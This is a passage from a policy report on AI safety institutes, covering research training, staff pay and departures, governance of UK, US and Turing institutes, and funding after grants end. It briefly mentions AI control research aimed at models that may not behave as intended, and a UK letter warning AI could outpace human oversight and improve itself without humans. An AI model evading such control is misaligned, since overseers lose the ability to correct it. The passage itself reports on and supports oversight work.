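| Breadth of technical understanding | 81% | 74% |
| Working in interdisciplinary teams | 80% | 64% |
| Applying knowledge and using technology | 70% | 72% |

These ratings are high, but they do not show that the centers were responsible. The NSF wanted to compare the graduates with similar students who had never worked in a center, but universities could not legally release information about former students without their consent, and nobody could ask for consent without first seeing the records. Abt instead used the supervisors' opinions of other employees, who may have had less education. In addition, nearly a quarter of the graduates Abt contacted did not put it in touch with a supervisor, and those on bad terms with their boss were probably more likely to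 refuse.

Students who chose a center may already have differed from other students. The centers offered teamwork and projects with companies, which would appeal most to students who already wanted to work that way. Professors may also have picked their strongest students for these well-equipped projects. The graduates' other activities suggest that many would have looked for similar experience anyway. Among those with doctorates, 63 percent had taken cross-disciplinary courses outside their center, and 44 percent had taken courses that a center developed or sponsored. Parker leaves open whether the students had sought out such experience or whether engineering education was changing for everyone.

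The graduates also rated how much the center and the rest of their graduate education had helped them at work. They gave the rest of their education more credit for their technical depth and contribution to technical work, two of the abilities their supervisors rated highest. They gave the center more credit for teamwork across disciplines and for understanding customers. These differences were small and not statistically significant, but they are what we would expect if the centers attracted good engineers and taught them to work with other people.

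When Abt asked graduates which part of the center had most affected their careers, 31 percent mentioned an internship or other real-world experience, the most common answer. A safety institute might therefore do more for its trainees by placing them in a team that tests models than by offering more courses.

### Canada's AI chairs

Canada tried to attract and keep researchers by giving selected professors at its three national AI institutes the title of Canada CIFAR AI Chair and five years of flexible research funding. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada examined the results in its evaluation of the second phase of the national AI strategy. The evaluation is dated January 2025, but it includes figures for the full fiscal year ending March 31, 2025, so the department must have finished it later. Its figures for the chairs end with the 2023–24 fiscal year.

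The number of chairs rose from 113 in 2021–22 to 129 in 2023–24, close to the target of 135 by March 2026. The chairs supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, almost twice the target of 160. They had already supervised 254 the year before, so the target was probably too low to be informative. The count also includes every graduate a chair supervised, and these professors would have supervised many of them without the title.

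The main evidence on attraction and retention is a survey that 72 of 120 chairs answered. Sixty-one percent of respondents had considered a research post abroad, including 21 percent who had also considered other posts in Canada. This suggests that many chairs had alternatives, but it does not show that the program determined their choice. Some may have considered posts they were never offered, and the survey did not include people who had refused a chair or left Canada. It also did not separate researchers who moved to Canada from those already there, so it cannot show how much of the effect was attraction and how much was retention.

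Eighty-five percent of the chairs said they valued the flexibility to recruit researchers and students, and 79 percent valued contact with the AI institutes. An institute that cannot match company salaries may still attract senior researchers by letting them build their own teams.

Canada's share of the world's top AI researchers fell while the program was growing. The evaluation cites figures from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, on the top 0.5 percent of AI researchers. Canada had 10 percent of this group in 2019, second only to the United States. By 2022 it had 3 percent and ranked sixth.

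A program can meet its targets while its country's share of leading researchers falls, because the targets count people in that country and the share also depends on growth elsewhere. If Canada went from 10 of the world's 100 leading researchers to 12 of 400, it would have 20 percent more of them, but its share would fall from 10 to 3 percent. The evaluators similarly explain that Canada's pool of AI researchers grew, but more slowly than other countries' pools.

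That may not be the whole explanation. If Canada had kept the same number of elite researchers, the world's total would have had to more than triple in three years for Canada's share to fall that far. Some of Canada's best researchers may therefore have left or been overtaken by others. The program's targets would not have shown this, because the number of chairs stays the same when a promising junior professor replaces a world leader.

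Canada might have lost more ground without the strategy, so the decline does not prove that it failed. The elite figures also end a year after the second phase began, before its delayed computing systems were ready. A better test would record how many researchers accept or refuse a chair, how many leave each year, and where they go. Those figures would show whether the program was losing the people it most wanted to keep.

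### Pay, contracts and security clearance

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for research scientists at £85,000 to £135,000 a year. The role is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff because it requires specialist expertise, according to another AISI advertisement. AISI's *Careers* page says that the institute divides technical salaries into base pay and a "technical talent allowance", and contributes 28.97 percent of base pay to a pension. For someone earning £110,000, of which £70,000 was base pay, that would be about £20,000 a year.

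This is a good package by public standards, but a frontier developer can also offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary, so the institute has to attract people in other ways. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming one of its research directors in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argues that coordination on AI is important and under-resourced. The institute also advertises early access to unreleased models and research free from commercial pressure.

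Other public employers pay much less. In September 2026, the Alan Turing Institute was advertising a fixed-term post in AI for cyber defense at £45,505 to £51,241. In July, it had offered £54,612 to £58,482 for another fixed-term defense post. But it also advertised a permanent job on language models at £96,000 to £115,000. The jobs probably differ in seniority, so the gap can't be attributed to security work alone. Still, the permanent post shows that public AI research can offer higher pay and long-term employment.

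Short contracts make it easier for an employer to change direction, but staff can lose their jobs when it does. During the Turing's shift toward defense work in 2025, its managers warned that more people would be made redundant or not have their contracts renewed, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. At a safety institute, short contracts would also add to the pressure on testers not to offend possible employers. Canada's five-year chairs are a better model for researchers whose work requires independence.

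Security clearance is another obstacle to recruiting researchers from abroad. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, and some jobs require no vetting. For jobs that do require it, the standard checks usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from California could start work on alignment immediately but might wait years to join a project involving secret intelligence. Keeping as much research as possible unclassified would therefore make recruitment easier.

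### Who has left the British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports having more than 100 technical staff without giving a turnover rate. That figure may be out of date, since it also appears on AISI's *About* page, which still describes Irving as chief scientist. Most of the evidence concerns prominent people, whose departures attract attention, and does not show how often ordinary researchers leave.

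Leadership has changed several times. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the founding members, left in August 2024 after two years in government (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later became interim director, replacing Oliver Ilott (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). The government then chose Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, as the next director (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

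Irving's departure was the most important one for alignment research. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving calls the institute "my favourite job to date" and gives a family move back to the San Francisco Bay Area as the reason for leaving. Irving also writes that the friction of working in government had eased as the institute produced results.

Other members of the alignment team left too. They and Irving founded a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, an organization that studies the theory of how AI models learn. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) covered its June launch under its original name, Sequent. The alignment team had run the £30 million Alignment Project, so the institute lost experience in making grants as well as in research.

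The field may not have lost anything, because the founders still work on alignment and Irving planned to continue advising the institute. Resolution aims to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. But it expects to compete for the few experienced researchers available and does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers. If other growing organizations make the same choice, training will depend even more on universities and public institutes.

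Some of the British institute's training is for officials rather than researchers. An AI safety specialist and a colleague at the institute developed a course that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The course could help the government use safety research, but it does not make up for a shortage of researchers.

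### Could public institutes absorb company staff?

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that political support for slowing AI is unlikely while outsiders cannot see what is happening inside the companies.

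On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and an adviser to the British institute, called on all safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to release. He accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources.

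In the letter, Bengio also invites readers to join organizations like LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He would therefore benefit if people followed his advice, though this does not make his argument wrong.

The main obstacle to hiring these people would be the field's shortage of experienced people to lead them, rather than money for salaries. A hundred researchers at the top of the British institute's advertised range would cost about £17 million a year, including pensions but not payroll taxes, offices or computing. That is roughly a quarter of its £66 million budget. But they would double its technical staff, and a research organization that doubles quickly needs experienced people to lead the new teams.

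The institute may not be hiring at the right time either. A version of its careers page that already listed Irving as a former employee showed no open technical research roles, so someone who resigned in response to Bengio's letter might have had no role there to apply for. Many such people would also have to leave the Bay Area for a lower salary in Britain, and some would have to wait years before they could do classified work.

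Some researchers would not be able to continue their work after moving from a company to an institute. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* acknowledges that some work is easier inside a company, such as experiments that need full access to the inner workings of the newest models. When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most valuable safety research was of this kind, but he came to think he was mistaken. Theory, research on open-weight models and much testing work can be done outside companies.

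Public institutes could probably absorb dozens of company researchers over a year or two, but not hundreds at once. They could prepare by keeping some jobs open all year, making offers before applicants resign, and starting security checks early. Governments could also give grants to nonprofits that can hire faster. Benton and the founders of Resolution chose this kind of nonprofit over a government institute.

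### When a trainee joins a frontier developer

The Engineering Research Centers were designed to train people for industry, so a graduate who joined a company counted as a success. The same outcome is harder to judge for a safety institute.

The best argument for counting a trainee's move to an AI company as a success is that companies build the models and decide which safeguards to use. When the British institute began research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from models that may not behave as intended, no developer had such measures in place. According to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Outside research can encourage such changes, but people inside a company have to make them. A former trainee who understands the method can do that and may also persuade colleagues to cooperate with outside testers.

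The opposing view is that the public has paid to train someone for an employer that could easily have paid for the training itself. The trainee may move on to making models more powerful. Bengio's concern is that even one who stays in safety may help a company release models sooner. Resolution gives two reasons for remaining independent of AI companies. It argues that their safety research has converged on too few approaches, and that it would be easier to raise the alarm from outside.

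The disagreement affects how an evaluator should judge a training program. Suppose an institute trains 20 fellows and also follows 20 finalists it rejected.

| Work two years later (invented figures) | Fellows | Rejected finalists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at a frontier developer | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Safety research elsewhere | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Other work | 8 | 11 | −3 |

The institute could report that 12 of its 20 fellows work in safety, but nine of the rejected finalists do too. Someone who values safety research wherever it happens would conclude that the program added three researchers, while someone who values only independent research would conclude that it left the field with one fewer.

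Whether the public benefits when a trainee joins a company depends on the job. A trainee who develops better safeguards at a company may do more good there than anywhere else. But few people can test a company's models for dangerous biological abilities, and they are hard to replace. When one of them joins that company, the public loses an independent check. An institute should therefore record both who employs its former trainees and what they work on, and update the record after several years, since people change jobs.

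An AI safety institute should also ask all applicants, including those it rejects, for permission to contact them later. Otherwise, it could face the same problem as the NSF, which could not find a comparison group after its students had graduated.

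## Who sets an institute's agenda

In 2025, managers at the Alan Turing Institute warned of redundancies after a long dispute about what the institute should work on. Its founding universities, its public funder and government ministers all had a say, and they wanted different things. The British and American AI safety institutes are government offices, which gives them a simpler chain of command but also makes it easier for a government to change what they do.

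### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity that receives core funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the state funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In 2023, EPSRC had a panel of mostly outside experts review the institute's previous five years and its plans for the next five. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found "clear value" in the institute's work and recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding, on four conditions.

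The first condition was a new governance structure. The panel called the existing one a barrier to the Turing acting as a national institute and wanted a board that represented more than the founding universities. Some researchers elsewhere felt shut out or saw the Turing as a competitor. Some also thought a single university could have done the Turing's research, though the panel heard the opposite view too.

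The other conditions were clear goals for the institute's new strategy, a business plan and a five-year financial plan. Financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute had spent all its public money. Nobody had settled what work the institute should do for the government, or how it should relate to other bodies, including the new AI Safety Institute.

The new strategy's three themes were defense and national security, the environment, and health care. The panel welcomed it as more focused. By March 2024 the institute had rewritten its constitutional documents, which its chief executive described as a major step toward serving the whole country. The research council awarded it £100 million that year.

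In July 2025, the science secretary wrote to the institute's board proposing that it focus on national security, defense and "sovereign capability", roughly a country's ability to meet its own technological needs. Only one of the three agreed themes clearly fitted that focus. A minister's answer from that September, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), shows that the government saw some progress but still thought the institute's project portfolio was too broad.

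The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, issued advice on the Alan Turing Institute in March 2026. UKRI published its midterm review in April. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praises the institute's scientific excellence but reports that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defense at its core. They also recommended clearer priorities, outside scientific advice, wider representation on the board, and an agreement with the research council on how to judge value for money.

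UKRI said it would help the institute's incoming chief executive produce a plan and measures of success by September 2026, and promised an independent assessment. On November 30, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. The timing suggests this review was the promised assessment. The verdict is encouraging but falls short of calling the institute's value for money satisfactory.

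### Mission, partners and ministers

A broad mission is the best-supported explanation for the Turing's difficulties, since the panel, the minister and UKRI all wanted a narrower one. But the panel also wanted the institute to bring together the country's experts, represent Britain abroad, stay impartial and have a defined role in relation to government, and these expectations made the mission hard to narrow. An institute meant to represent a whole field cannot easily drop a subject, because researchers in that subject will object. It also has to cooperate with universities that compete with it for grants and staff.

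The university partners' role is less clear. The panel blamed the governance structure, but the institute had changed its constitution by March 2024 and the dissatisfaction continued. UKRI was still asking for wider representation on the board two years later, so the change may have been too small. It is also possible that the universities were never the main problem.

Changes in the government's priorities explain part of the 2026 verdict. A Turing project on climate or health supported the agreed strategy in 2024, but by 2026 the same project probably counted as evidence of poor strategic alignment. The institute had spent part of its five-year award on goals the government no longer put first. Those changes do not explain the criticism of its value for money, because the panel had already found weak financial oversight in 2023.

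A government is entitled to change its priorities, and there were good reasons to want more research on security. But changing them partway through an award disrupts the work of researchers who have already hired staff and begun long projects. The Turing had to adopt new priorities, whereas the NSF withheld money from an engineering center to hold it to what the center itself had proposed.

The lesson about partners applies poorly to AI safety institutes, which usually have no founding universities and cover a narrower subject, but the lesson about money applies better. The Alan Turing Institute was legally independent, and the science secretary only proposed the change of direction. But an institute that needs public money to pay its rent and core staff is in a weak position to refuse such a proposal.

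### The American center

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden, and the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" when it renamed the institute in 2025. No law had established the institute, so the administration could rename it without Congress's approval.

In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved the bill to put the center into law. According to Roll Call, the bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Either amount would only permit spending, since Congress provides the money in separate legislation.

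The center was losing its leaders at the time. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account, published in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

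The evidence for the informal reporting line is therefore weaker than the evidence for the lack of a permanent director and the missing reports. Publication had stopped by August, apparently before the White House made its request, so the request probably does not explain why the reports stopped. The lack of a permanent director might explain it, since an acting director with another full-time job may be reluctant to approve a controversial report.

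The center stopped publishing its own findings about particular models, which are the results most likely to embarrass a developer. The DualChem results and the center's draft guidance on uplift still became public.

Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Defenders argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center would benefit from both, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

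The White House may also be able to get more cooperation from companies than the center can. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, made the September request to keep new models from British testers. An office with that much influence could presumably help the center get models earlier. It could also tell the center which results to keep private.

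The center's latest name is weaker evidence of its agenda than the 2025 name was, because the presidential order behind it applies across the government. Even NASA is changing its communications to match, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page the agency has since updated. If Congress passed the House bill as written, the center would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name since 2023, and its abbreviation would again be CAISI.

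### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has been close to the prime minister's office from the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Until September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was giving up both full-time jobs for personal reasons but would remain at the institute as vice-chair.

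The institute is a directorate, a unit inside a ministry. It describes itself as "like a startup in the government", with official authority and the agility of a private company. Being part of a ministry also exposes it to reorganizations. The July 2026 merger left it unclear which ministry the institute formally belonged to, and by September the minister for AI was writing to Parliament from the Cabinet Office.

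When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it also changed the emphasis of the work. A ministerial letter, UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, describes a partnership with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study crime and security, and mentions continuing work with defense scientists and the national cybersecurity agency. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government promised that the institute would test models from any country, whether open or closed.

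The same statement warned of future risks that might not come from misuse of AI, which left room for research on losing control of it. The institute went on funding alignment research under its new name. It also kept publishing, and in June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, along with some of its evaluation software. So the government added security work without ending the older research, although the institute may have devoted a smaller share of its effort to that research than it otherwise would have.

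By October 2026, people were debating whether an institute that only studies AI was enough. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The government sees the institute's role as gathering evidence to inform its decisions, so critics are objecting partly to the limited role ministers gave it.

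Before the institute was renamed, the government said it would put it on a statutory footing, meaning that a law would define it, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

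The institute's position inside government also affects how Parliament can question it. In September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons business committee complained in a letter, published by UK Parliament, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members would be away. The chair wrote that this was not how public bodies should work with Parliament. The institute gave evidence in October, on the same panel as senior government officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic appeared first, followed by representatives of four AI companies.

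### The letter of November 29

In a letter dated November 29, 2026, AI Security Institute directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (AI Security Institute, 2026). They described this conclusion as highly uncertain. They also reported that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

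Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and the government published it on GOV.UK that afternoon. The prime minister also announced four principles for international talks on AI: human control, transparency, independent checks on developers, and making the most of AI's benefits. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript.

The warning became stronger as others repeated it. According to the passage Burnham read out, it was highly uncertain how far AI would speed up its own development, including whether it could build better AI without human involvement. Burnham then added that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed Burnham's words to the institute. Because the government published the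 letter, readers could check what the institute had written.

The episode shows that a government office can get a serious warning to the prime minister and the public within two days. But the warning suited Burnham, who had already decided to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency in 2027, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen to a letter that criticized government policy. The effect on legislation was also limited. In early December, the business secretary rejected compulsory independent testing, although independent checks were among the principles Burnham had just announced.

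### Comparing forms of control

The British and American institutes are both directorates in practice. The main alternatives are a body established by law, a charity like the Turing, and a public funder that makes its own grant decisions. The table shows the advantages and risks of each form.

| Form | Example | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial directorate | The British and American institutes | Speed, access to ministers and secret information, official authority | Ministers can redirect it or withhold its findings |
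| Statutory body | The American center, if the House bill passes | Duties that outlast one government, and possibly legal powers | Slow to create or change; still needs a budget and a director |
| Charity founded by universities | The Alan Turing Institute | Freedom to publish, and close ties to academic researchers | A mission that grows too broad; dependence on public money |
| Arm's-length funder | UKRI | Can support several independent groups; experts choose the projects | Little direct access to models; may pass on ministers' priorities |

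There are only one or two examples of each form, too few to show how often these problems occur. To illustrate how the forms differ, suppose testers find that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons just after the government has signed a large contract with the model's developer.

A directorate is likely to have tested the model before release, and it could warn the prime minister of a danger the same day it found one. But a minister who regrets the timing can delay the report, so the public might never hear of the danger. A charity's trustees could decide to publish, but the developer might not have given the charity the model. A funder would depend on one of its grantees finding the danger after release, when attackers could already be using the model.

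The law that creates an institute could give it both early access and a duty to publish. It might require the institute to publish its findings within 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker, unless a minister gave Parliament a reason for delay. The institute would not have to become a regulator, so it could keep much of the trust that makes companies cooperate. But a law cannot guarantee enough money or a capable director. It can also become outdated quickly, so it should define the institute's purpose and leave the choice of tests to its staff.

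A funder can be less independent of ministers than it appears. UKRI's review recommended much the same change at the Turing as the science secretary had proposed nine months earlier. The reviewers may have reached that view independently, but the institute faced the same demand from both UKRI and the minister. Independence from ministers also does not remove conflicts of interest. A letter published by UK Parliament raised concerns that the chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research at arm's length, had accepted a global lobbying role. The letter is not evidence that the role affected any grant.

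The contrast between the British and American institutes suggests that legal form is only part of the explanation. Both are government offices with close ties to the head of government, yet in 2026 the British institute kept publishing while the American one stopped releasing its assessments of models. The British institute also had a much larger budget and less leadership turnover.

A directorate's most useful protection is probably a standing rule that it publishes its findings by a fixed deadline. A government could adopt such a rule without legislation. It could also publish any instructions ministers give the institute, and appoint the director for a fixed term. A later government could abandon these measures, but it would have to do so openly. The Turing's experience is also a reason to make major changes of mission at scheduled reviews, and to give researchers enough money to finish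 work they started under the previous mission.

An institute can also divide its work among these forms. Testing unreleased models requires the access and authority of government, but much alignment research can be done without them. If an independent funder supports that research at several universities and nonprofits, a minister cannot redirect the whole field by redirecting the institute. The British institute's own grants offer less protection because the same ministers oversee them and the institute.

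## What survives when the grant ends

A government that dislikes an institute's work can redirect it or let the money run out. Most research center grants end on a set date anyway, and the best evidence of what happens next comes from the American Engineering Research Centers. The NSF calls the end of its program funding "graduation" and expects a center to support itself from then on. Most graduated centers have survived, but usually with less money and more short-term work for companies.

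### The 2010 survey of graduated centers

By January 2010, 33 centers had graduated. Williams and Lewis (2010) surveyed the centers' directors for the NSF in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*. Twenty-six replied, 19 offered to explain further, and 14 of those 19 completed a longer questionnaire.

Twenty-seven of the 33 centers (82 percent) were still operating. Williams and Lewis judged that 23 of the 27 kept all the defining features of an Engineering Research Center, such as interdisciplinary research on whole engineering systems.

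These figures are less reliable than they look. The directors were judging their own centers in a survey paid for by an agency that might fund them again. The breakdown of replies by year suggests that all six closed centers replied but only 20 of the 27 surviving centers did, and Williams and Lewis do not explain how they classified the other seven.

"Still operating" also covers a wide range. Two survivors had shrunk to one or two professors, and four had turned into larger institutes, consortia or university departments. An MIT center, one of the six counted as closed, had merged into a successor with its own NSF award. The survey left out centers that never graduated. The NSF had created 54 centers by the end of 2009 and was still funding 15, so six had left the program early. If none of those six survived, the survival rate falls to 69 percent.

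*Research Center Sustainability and Survival* (Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2005 NSF follow-up of 16 centers, including any that had closed. Only eight replied. All eight were still running, but that is little evidence of how the others fared.

### Why the average is misleading

The surviving centers had a mean income of about $6 million a year but a median of only about $2 million, because a few centers were very large. Incomes ranged from $0.3 million to $50 million, and the largest center, at Mississippi State University, alone raised the mean by about $2 million.

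That center is a poor guide to what others can expect. After graduating in 2001, it became a confederation of five centers that share an interest in high-performance computing and study subjects as varied as vehicle materials and satellite images of farmland. Its budget grew from about $17 million to almost $50 million.

The median is a better guide. At its height, the NSF's program funding averaged over $4 million a year per center, and a typical survivor had about half that amount from all sources. The University of Florida's center for particle engineering was close to typical, with about $2 million a year five years after graduating, a third of its former income. More than 80 percent of all graduated centers reported less money than before, as did more than 70 percent of the survivors.

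### What the centers lost

Program funding had made up between a third and a half of a typical center's income, but when it ended, some activities shrank more than others. Directors could spend NSF money fairly freely, so they had used it for things nobody else would fund, including long-term and risky research, technicians and equipment, undergraduates' work in the laboratories, and outreach to schools. These activities were the most at risk when the NSF stopped paying.

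The survey shows this most clearly for students. Professors could often find project grants to support graduate students, but seldom to support undergraduates.

| Share of centers with fewer people than before graduation | All centers that replied | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 70% | 57% |
| Graduate students | 57% | 40% |
| Faculty | 62% | 47% |

Sixty percent of centers had also eliminated the education director position. Two thirds of the surviving centers reported damage to teamwork, cooperation between departments and their focus on whole systems.

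The evidence on fundamental research is less consistent. Williams and Lewis list it among the most vulnerable activities, and most centers reported taking on more short-term, applied projects as they relied more on industry. Yet only a few reported doing less fundamental research across disciplines. Some may have added applied projects without dropping older work, or directors may have been reluctant to admit a decline. The shift toward industry also had benefits, as more than 70 percent of centers reported more patents, licenses and other technology transfers.

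Companies told the centers that they valued long-term research, but most would not pay for it. Some also found it harder to justify their membership fees once the NSF had left, and asked why the agency had abandoned the research if it was good.

### Which centers survived

According to Williams and Lewis, the most successful centers had several things in common. Their universities were committed to keeping them, and some contributed up to $1 million a year. A core of professors stayed because the centers offered equipment and collaborators they could not easily find elsewhere. Professors, administrators and companies had all helped plan the transition, and capable managers had kept the confidence of all three groups.

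These links are judgments that Williams and Lewis call qualitative, not estimates of cause and effect. They found no single factor that determined success. A university may commit to a center because the center already looks likely to survive. Eight of the ten most successful centers had planned to continue much as before, compared with three of the eight that struggled most. This could mean that centers do best when they build on their strengths, but a center whose subject is going out of fashion may have to change.

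The case for early planning has the same weakness. About half of the surviving centers had started planning by their sixth year, while more than a third waited until the last two or three years of funding. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* sensibly advises starting by year three and having a business plan by year five, but the survey did not compare survival rates for early and late planners. All the closed centers belonged to the program's first four classes, which generally planned late but had also had the most time to close.

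Many early centers had hoped to win a second award. Nine applied and three succeeded, all from the class of 1985. Only one of the three completed a full second term, and another, at Purdue University, later closed. About half of the unsuccessful applicants thought losing had reduced their support from industry, and over a third thought it had hurt their reputation. The NSF had come to require a substantially new vision for a second award, so a center could not win one just by continuing useful work.

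The NSF reduced funding over the last two years of a grant, which gave centers some time to adjust, and a few gained more time by saving company membership fees from earlier years. Even so, three quarters of the centers thought the NSF had been too optimistic about self-support. Most agreed that ten years was long enough to establish a center but complained about how suddenly the money stopped.

### Why some centers closed

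Gray and colleagues studied a separate NSF program for smaller centers, which depend mainly on membership fees from companies. The NSF gave the average multi-university center only about $220,000 a year. Roughly two thirds of the centers launched in the program's first thirty years were still operating.

The researchers also examined four centers that failed. Some lacked something basic, such as a doctoral program to supply researchers. Others planned poorly for the end of NSF funding, lost their university's support, or had no suitable successor when a leader left, and one problem often led to another.

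Four cases can show how a center fails, but not which problem is most dangerous. An older study, *Factors in the Success or Failure of Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers*, has a similar limitation. It identified 22 factors but covered only 23 centers, too few to separate the factors' effects.

The University of Colorado's center for optical computing, one of the Engineering Research Centers that closed, planned to live on royalties from its inventions, and the university had agreed to let it keep them. For the first few years the royalties brought in only about $30,000 a year. When they passed $1 million in 2005, the dean of engineering canceled the agreement and took the money for the college. The center never recovered. Its financial plan had worked, but it had no way to stop the university from taking the income.

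North Carolina State University's center had largely finished its job. It developed a new way of processing silicon wafers, which the semiconductor industry adopted. Its first director left, other key professors retired, and companies lost interest in funding large university centers in the field. The researchers tried to start a center on molecular devices but could not raise enough money. The original center closed, but its laboratories remained in use and its professors continued their research with individual grants. More than 180 of its roughly 210 graduates had gone into industry.

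### Evidence from the Nordic countries

Sweden's Competence Centres brought universities and companies together for ten years, with the government, the universities and industry each paying about a third. In *Long Term Industrial Impacts of the Swedish Competence Centres*, Stern, Arnold and colleagues (2013) conclude from international experience that once a large subsidy ends, centers either close or move much closer to the market. The study relies on Williams and Lewis for its account of life after funding, so it does not independently confirm the American results.

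Its evidence on companies is more useful. Years after most of the funding had ended, the companies interviewed were still earning money or cutting costs because of work they had done with the centers. Stern and colleagues put these gains at 1.3–1.9 billion kronor in 2012 alone, excluding one exceptionally profitable case. That is roughly what the government had spent on the program in ten years. They warn that the centers may not have caused all of these gains. But a center's benefits can continue after its funding stops, so counting surviving centers is a poor way to measure a program's lasting value.

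The Nordic centers of excellence do more basic research, and there is little evidence on what happens to them after their funding ends. Staff at four biomedical centers told Langfeldt and colleagues that they had plenty of other research income but few substitutes for long-term, flexible money. This suggests they would face the same problem as the American centers. However, the centers in the study still had their grants, and Langfeldt and colleagues called for research on what happens afterwards.

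### How today's safety institutes get their money

The British, American and Canadian AI safety institutes are government offices, so they do not reach the end of a grant as a university center does. But their funding is less secure than that status suggests.

| Institute | Public money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Not stated for the extra £120 million |
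| United States | Up to $10 million for 2026 | Congress decides each year |
| Canada | C$50 million, committed in 2024 | Five years |

Britain has been the most generous from the beginning. In 2023 it gave the institute's forerunner an initial £100 million, more than twice Canada's five-year commitment of C$50 million. The House bill would authorize more money for the American center but would not guarantee it.

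The value of Britain's extra £120 million depends on how long it has to last, which HM Treasury did not specify. If the institute spent the money evenly over three years, its budget would rise to £106 million a year and then fall by 38 percent. Over six years, the budget would rise to £86 million a year and then fall by 23 percent. With the six-year schedule, the institute would have less to spend each year but could hire permanent staff with more confidence.

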